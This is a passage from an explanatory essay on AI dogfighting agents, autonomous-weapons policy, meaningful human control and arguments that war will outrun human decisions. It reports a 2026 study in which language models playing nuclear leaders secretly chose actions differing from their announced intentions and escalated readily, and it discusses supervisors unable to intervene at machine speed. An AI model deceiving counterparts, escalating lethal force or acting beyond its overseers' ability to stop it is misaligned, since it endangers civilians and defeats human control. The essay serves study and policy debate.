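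### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want a different standard, meaningful human control, which has no agreed definition. Most versions require that the weapon behave predictably, that a person know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, that this person have time to stop it, and that someone answer for the result. The directive classifies a weapon by who selected the target, whereas meaningful human control depends much more on what that person knew and could still do when the weapon fired.

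An armed version of the 2020 agent would do badly by this standard. Someone would have made a real decision by assigning the opponent, but could not have reversed it. People who think control can be exercised entirely in advance might accept this for a short fight against one identified aircraft, but those who want a chance to intervene would not.

The safety pilots of 2023 did have that chance. Kohler writes that "lack of independent control" was one reason machine learning had historically been barred from flight-critical systems, and the pilots' separate switch addressed that concern. But the switch protected the aircraft and its crew. The published accounts describe no test in which the agent lined up on the wrong aircraft and a pilot had to notice, so the fact that nobody used the switch is not evidence about whether a person could have caught a bad shot in time.

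The 2026 intercepts would probably be the easiest of the three to bring under meaningful human control. Flying to an intercept position usually gives a jet's crew more time to check the track and call off the attack than a head-on gun pass does. The extra time comes from the slower task, not from the agent's skill.

The two standards come apart most clearly when the situation changes after a person has chosen the target. Suppose a pilot designates a flight of four enemy fighters and the agent chases them for ten minutes, by which time they are passing close to an airliner. The weapon is semi-autonomous throughout, because the pilot selected the flight. Whether it is under meaningful control depends on whether the pilot can see the airliner and stop the attack. (The pilot would also have legal duties, which the directive repeats.)

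Conversely, a ship's gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles is autonomous under the directive, but many supporters of meaningful human control could accept it because it fires at objects in a small area while a sailor watches and can turn it off. The labels "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" therefore don't establish whether a weapon is under human control.

### From flying well to choosing lawfully

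The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and military targets from civilian objects. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law also forbids attacking a pilot who is parachuting from a stricken aircraft.

The AlphaDogfight agents had no chance to learn lawful target selection. Each fight contained one other aircraft, which was always an enemy and never surrendered, so there was no wrong target and no penalty for hitting one. An agent never scored more by holding fire than by taking a good shot. The 5–0 score is therefore no evidence either way about whether the agents could select targets lawfully.

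The 2026 flights add only a little evidence. An infrared track gives the position and movement of a hot object, but it does not by itself show whose aircraft it is or what its crew intends.

Air combat is in some ways a favourable setting for machines, because there are few civilians at altitude and airliners look and behave differently from fighters. People still make terrible mistakes there. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. More precise aim would not have prevented this. Software might one day identify aircraft more reliably than that crew did, but showing this would take trials with airliners, friendly jets and decoys.

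Bill Gray's view that the X-62A's lessons apply to any autonomous task is fair with respect to method. The engineers learned how to put changing software on a real aircraft and keep it within limits. A team testing target selection would need the same skills, but it would also need different tests.

Opponents have a stronger argument that does not depend on how well the agents choose. If a fighter can manoeuvre and fire faster than its supervisor can follow, they say, the supervisor's control is nominal. The head-on passes support this argument because, in the simulator and in the air, they left only a second or two for a supervisor to notice that something was wrong, decide that it mattered and reach for a switch.

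The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A fighter whose supervisor could not do this would not meet the definition, even if it had an off switch, and so would not qualify for the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons. But it could still be approved as an autonomous weapon without effective supervision.

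Supporters can answer that the important judgment comes earlier, when a person commits the fighter to attack. This is reasonable for a dogfight, which is very fast but usually starts soon after someone has identified the opponent, so the facts have little time to change. The answer gets weaker as the range and the delay increase, as they can in the combat beyond visual range that DARPA's AIR programme deals with. There the supervisor may have more time to act but less certainty about what the target is.

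### The rules in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and required yearly reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so citations of Directive 3000.09 should specify the version.

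A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary of Defense how the department would manage the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and said an adversary could trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. The successful attacks on the Go program KataGo show that this worry is realistic for learned software.

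The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants operating by October 2027.

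The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting a directive. It would also go further than the directive by requiring systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or shut them down, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would also have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

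The draft would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Official accounts of the X-62A's dogfights lack this kind of information.

The provisions do not ban lethal autonomous weapons, which the committee largely endorsed. It urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its only absolute prohibition covers decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text does not spell out what human judgment would look like. The provisions become binding only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill, and it is unclear what happened to them after the committee stage.

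International rules are further off. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, has 128 member states and decides by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker over the week. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. On the last night, Russia still rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed.

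The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, and expects states that want binding rules to seek them outside the convention, where neither country would have a veto.

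## Does it show that war will outrun human decisions?

The idea that war will become too fast for people is older than the AlphaDogfight Trials. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. The article describes scenes in which swarming weapons sense, decide and attack without people (C4ISRNET, 2017). Husain and Allen define hyperwar by its speed, which comes from automating decisions, and by the number of actions that can happen at once. People would give "broad, high-level inputs", and machines would make thousands of smaller decisions with no further instruction.

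The dogfight came into the argument later, as an illustration. *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (Husain, 2021) starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat by Air Force colonel John Boyd. Husain argues that if AI speeds up every stage, an enemy with a slower loop can't respond. Husain cites AI that reads chest X-rays as evidence for perception, and AlphaDogfight as evidence for action, wrongly giving the score as 5–1. For decisions, which hyperwar mostly depends on, Husain cites no result and only sketches how an AI might compare the forces in each square of a battlefield grid.

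Other writers connect the dogfight more loosely to war outrunning human decisions. Scharre used it to show that an agent is free of "the slowness of human cognition or reflexes". But he doesn't mention it when he discusses wars that escape human control in *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and he calls that outcome "unlikely in the near- or even mid-term". Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Carnegie Council (2021) that replacing a fighter's pilot with a machine changes decisions only at a very tactical level, but that such changes "pile up into something more significant". He thinks there must be a "firebreak" somewhere above the battlefield where people take over, but said it wasn't clear where.

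### From a fast duel to an unwanted war

Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. In a duel, a machine reacts faster than a person.
2. A force that waits for human approval therefore loses to one that doesn't.
3. Each side, to avoid losing, lets its machines decide when to fire.
4. The two sides' machines react to each other too fast for anyone to stop them.
5. A small clash grows into a war that neither side chose.

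The dogfight supports the claim about duels under the simulator's conditions, where fast, precise aim decided most of the fights. It gives little support to the rest of the argument.

The match did not test the claim that forces which wait for people will lose. Banger flew by hand, so it compared a person's flying with a machine's, not an agent that needs permission to shoot with one that doesn't. To test the claim, an air force would have to fly the same agent on both sides, make one side wait for a person to approve each shot, and count the losses, including any friendly or civilian aircraft hit. Waiting would probably be a serious disadvantage if the request came during a head-on pass. It would be almost no disadvantage if an officer could approve the attack before the aircraft met.

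As Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall treated it as settled that war would outrun human decisions. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said at a defence forum on 2 December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He said people could supervise, but "if you try to intervene you are going to lose". In a remark to The Times that Sir WakWak reposted on the social network Nostr, Kendall said that making or not making "individual decisions" was "the difference between winning and losing". He added that opponents would not limit themselves this way.

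Neither remark mentions a dogfight. The X-62A had flown against a crewed F-16 less than three months before the forum, and Kendall may have had those flights in mind, but they did not test what a side loses by waiting either. At the same forum, Gen. David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, agreed that speed was changing war but drew a different conclusion. He wanted algorithms to sort the data so that analysts could "make that human decision".

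Air defence offers better evidence that militaries will delegate firing when they think delay is fatal. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that since at least the 1980s countries have had systems that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because people would be too slow. They have seldom used the automatic modes in conflict, and in 2003 Patriot batteries hit friendly forces. Scharre also reports a strong belief among senior US officers that people should stay in the loop. A rival's decision to delegate could weaken that belief. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. To show that both sides will delegate, one would need to know what rivals have fielded and what orders govern its use, which a contest between research teams can't reveal.

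### How long decisions take

The agent's quicker reactions save a fraction of a second, and how much that matters depends on how long the decision takes. Scharre mentions that OpenAI gave its Dota 2 agents a delay of 200 milliseconds, or ten control steps in the AlphaDogfight simulator, to match human reaction times. At the other extreme, Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis total 43 hours.

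Combat beyond visual range falls in between. Suppose a missile averages 900 metres per second and its target, 70 kilometres away, flies towards it at 250. The missile arrives after 70,000/(900 + 250), or about 61 seconds.

| Event | Duration | Equivalent in 20-millisecond control steps |
|---|---|---|
| One control step | 0.02 seconds | 1 |
| Human reaction, as set for the Dota 2 agents | 0.2 seconds | 10 |
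| Head-on pass through the weapon engagement zone | 1.6 seconds | 78 |
| Missile flight in the example | 61 seconds | about 3,000 |
| Simulated duel of two minutes | 120 seconds | 6,000 |
| Response to a nuclear warning, if leaders have ten minutes | 600 seconds | 30,000 |
| Recorded White House meetings, October 1962 | 43 hours | 7.7 million |

The duel in the table is at the long end. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the agent won all five rounds in under two minutes.

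A saving of 0.2 seconds is an eighth of the head-on pass but only a three-hundredth of the missile's flight, and it is negligible in a cabinet meeting. In the longer decisions, people spend far more time than that gathering information, checking it and arguing about it. A pilot who spends 30 seconds working out whose aircraft is on the radar has used half the missile's flight time. Software that identified aircraft reliably could save much of that time, but the dogfight agents learned a different skill.

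Fast fighters therefore can't directly shorten a president's deliberations, but they could do so indirectly if events at the front moved so quickly that leaders were always discussing a situation that had already changed.

### Flash war

Scharre calls the extreme case a "flash war", a name that comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 an investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to a US share index. The program sold at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, exchanging more than 27,000 in 14 seconds. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index was briefly down by about 9% on the day, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. The damage came from how the programs' rules interacted and did not require any program to malfunction.

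A military version might begin with a patrol drone that points its targeting radar at an approaching aircraft. The other side's software classifies the radar signal as the start of an attack and fires. The first side's missile batteries then fire back, and commanders on both sides learn of the exchange only after it has grown large.

An automatic safeguard helped to end the 2010 fall in prices by stopping trading in the index contracts for five seconds at the exchange that handled them. Prices steadied when trading resumed. Regulators later added similar circuit breakers for individual shares. Circuit breakers work because every trade passes through an operator that can halt all the traders at once. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of that day's trades.

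Opposing armies have no such operator, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. A side that pauses alone may be hit while it waits, and it can't easily check whether the enemy's machines have paused too. Scharre sees "no good way" to build a circuit breaker for war. Each side can still restrict its own weapons by area, time or number of shots, and commanders can keep a telephone line open to the other side. But the pressure to be faster also pushes each side to loosen those restrictions.

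AlphaDogfight set rival systems against one another at machine speed. But it could not have produced a flash war, because an agent had no way to warn its opponent or withdraw, and no fight could set off a wider conflict.

Fighters are also slower than trading programs in ways that better software won't change. A program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, while a fighter carries only a handful of missiles, each of which may take a minute to arrive, and must then land to rearm. The analogy with trading fits cyberattacks and large automated missile forces better. Evidence for or against it would have to come from exercises in which many separately built systems misinterpret one another's actions while human supervisors try to stop them.

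### What wargames show about escalation

RAND, a US research organisation, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which Payne described to Carnegie Council from memory. People played the United States and its allies against China in a crisis in East Asia, and the organisers told them to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. Each side had a different mix of human and machine control, and the players were unsure of the enemy's mix. They tended to assume that the enemy's system was more autonomous and more likely to escalate, so they escalated first.

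As far as Payne knew, the game involved no computers. The spiral came from what people believed about the other side's machines, and those beliefs can be wrong. If the same thing happens in a real crisis, exaggerated accounts of what an AI pilot can do are themselves somewhat dangerous.

Payne's own experiment, published in February 2026, used real AI. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one,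 to represent an accident, and notified only the side that had made the choice.

No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Deadlines strongly affected who won. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude won all of its open-ended games and a third of those with a time limit. The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, citing New Scientist, reports that the models treated nuclear escalation as a strategic move in 95% of the games. That figure is not the rate of all-out nuclear war, which Payne says was rare.

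These players had almost nothing in common with a dogfight agent. They had learned from text rather than simulated fights, and they wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning (some 2,400 a turn), roughly three times as many as Kennedy's advisers spoke in the recorded meetings. Because the models escalated after lengthy deliberation, the experiment is evidence about their judgment but not about the effects of speed.

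Payne's tournament also had no human players, so it is hard to know how people would have played the same game. Payne does cite an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario. Every game in the tournament ended with a winner, which may have made compromise less attractive than it is to a real government.

### Judgment and the time for it

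Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay doubt that AI will push people out of war. In a 2020 paper for Brookings, they question the common claim that replacing soldiers with AI will speed up combat and make accidental escalation more likely. They separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which decides what outcomes are worth. Machine learning makes prediction easier. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they conclude that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and that because both may be scarce in war, the human role becomes more important.

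The dogfight fits their distinction well. The agent had perfect data and a fixed scoring rule, so it needed no judgment in their sense. In a crisis, the main question may be whether to shoot at all, and governments often disagree internally about the answer.

Hunter and Bowen (2023) go further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, arguing that machine learning works by induction, generalising from past examples, whereas command requires abduction, finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence in a situation that may be new. They think more data and computing power will not overcome this limitation, so we can learn little about command from success in a game. They also cite Goldfarb and Lindsay, who doubt AlphaDogfight's value as evidence because a simpler threat fooled an agent that had grown used to complex ones.

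The warning against generalising from a duel to command is sound, but the claim that machines can't do this kind of reasoning looks weaker than it did in 2023. When an opponent's signals did not match its actions, one of Payne's models offered deliberate deception and poor impulse control as possible explanations, then assumed deception. That is an attempt to explain incomplete evidence. In 2021, Payne listed "What do you intend?" among the questions that machines struggle with. The models now answer such questions at length, but it is harder to establish whether anyone should rely on the answers.

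One reply to the critics is that automation at the tactical level can use up the time people need to exercise judgment, whether or not machines have good judgment themselves. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *A Dogfight Renews Concerns About AI's Lethal Potential*, wondered whether rapid, swarm-like robotic force was "really consistent with a human being in the loop". Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, warning that human approval may not ensure control once AI has shortened the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern included systems that identify and recommend targets but leave a person to formally approve the strike.

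DARPA's answer has been to give people higher-level decisions. After the 2020 match, Dan Javorsek told Popular Science (*Watch a computer clobber a human pilot*) that machines could handle "low-level, maneuvering, tactical tasks" while people became battle managers who interpreted an opponent's context and intent. This works if the battle manager has time to act on those interpretations, which the trials did not test because they had no battle manager.

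### Did the dogfight speed up an arms race?

Three weeks after the match, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told a Pentagon conference on AI that it had shown algorithms outperforming people in virtual dogfights, and he promised a real-world contest with full-size aircraft in 2024. According to DeMay and colleagues, DARPA already planned to finish ACE with tests on full-size aircraft such as F-16s, so Esper was linking the victory to an existing plan. The X-62A's dogfights came in 2023, ahead of the promised date.

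Some people used the result to call for faster work on AI. Jazmin Furtado and Chris Dylewski wrote in January 2021 that AlphaDogfight "should scare the Air Force straight" into expanding its AI work. Husain, whose company developed AI for flying aircraft, responded to the score by asking "why aren't we moving faster to embrace the inevitable?" These arguments don't show that a government accelerated because of them.

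Other countries have similar technology. In a Chinese drone fight reported by FLYING, the human operator made the first move and the AI won in 90 seconds. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter. The agent manoeuvred the jet for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire, which is in some ways a harder problem than DARPA's dogfights. Sweden and Germany are US allies, so the Gripen flights are better evidence of commercial competition and of how widely the technology has spread than of a race with the United States, though people often read both the Gripen flights and the Chinese fight as part of such a race.

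Showing that the American result made China hurry would require Chinese documents that cite it as a reason, or a shift in Chinese spending after August 2020. Chinese interest in machine-speed war certainly predates the match. Years earlier, Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's Command College had predicted that combat would reach a "singularity" at which people must hand most decisions to machines.

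American plans also have several causes. Fortune reported that by May 2024 the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes with AI, the first to operate by 2028. Kendall had already given the figure of 1,000 in March 2023, before the X-62A had faced a human pilot. The 2020 match may have made such a fleet easier to justify, but officials usually cite China as the reason for the hurry. Adm. Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a defence forum that AI could give "decision superiority" and so deter aggression, according to GovCIO Media.

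US leaders pushed again in 2026 for the military to adopt AI faster. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper calling for Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, quotes the Secretary of War's demand for AI adoption at "wartime speed". Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Policies like these, whatever inspired them, make the military more likely to delegate decisions to machines.

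The published reasons for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command concern numbers and price rather than hyperwar, so they don't depend on the AI having beaten Banger. When Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, he compared cheap drones to the English longbows that beat armoured French knights at Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapons used against them. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't come.
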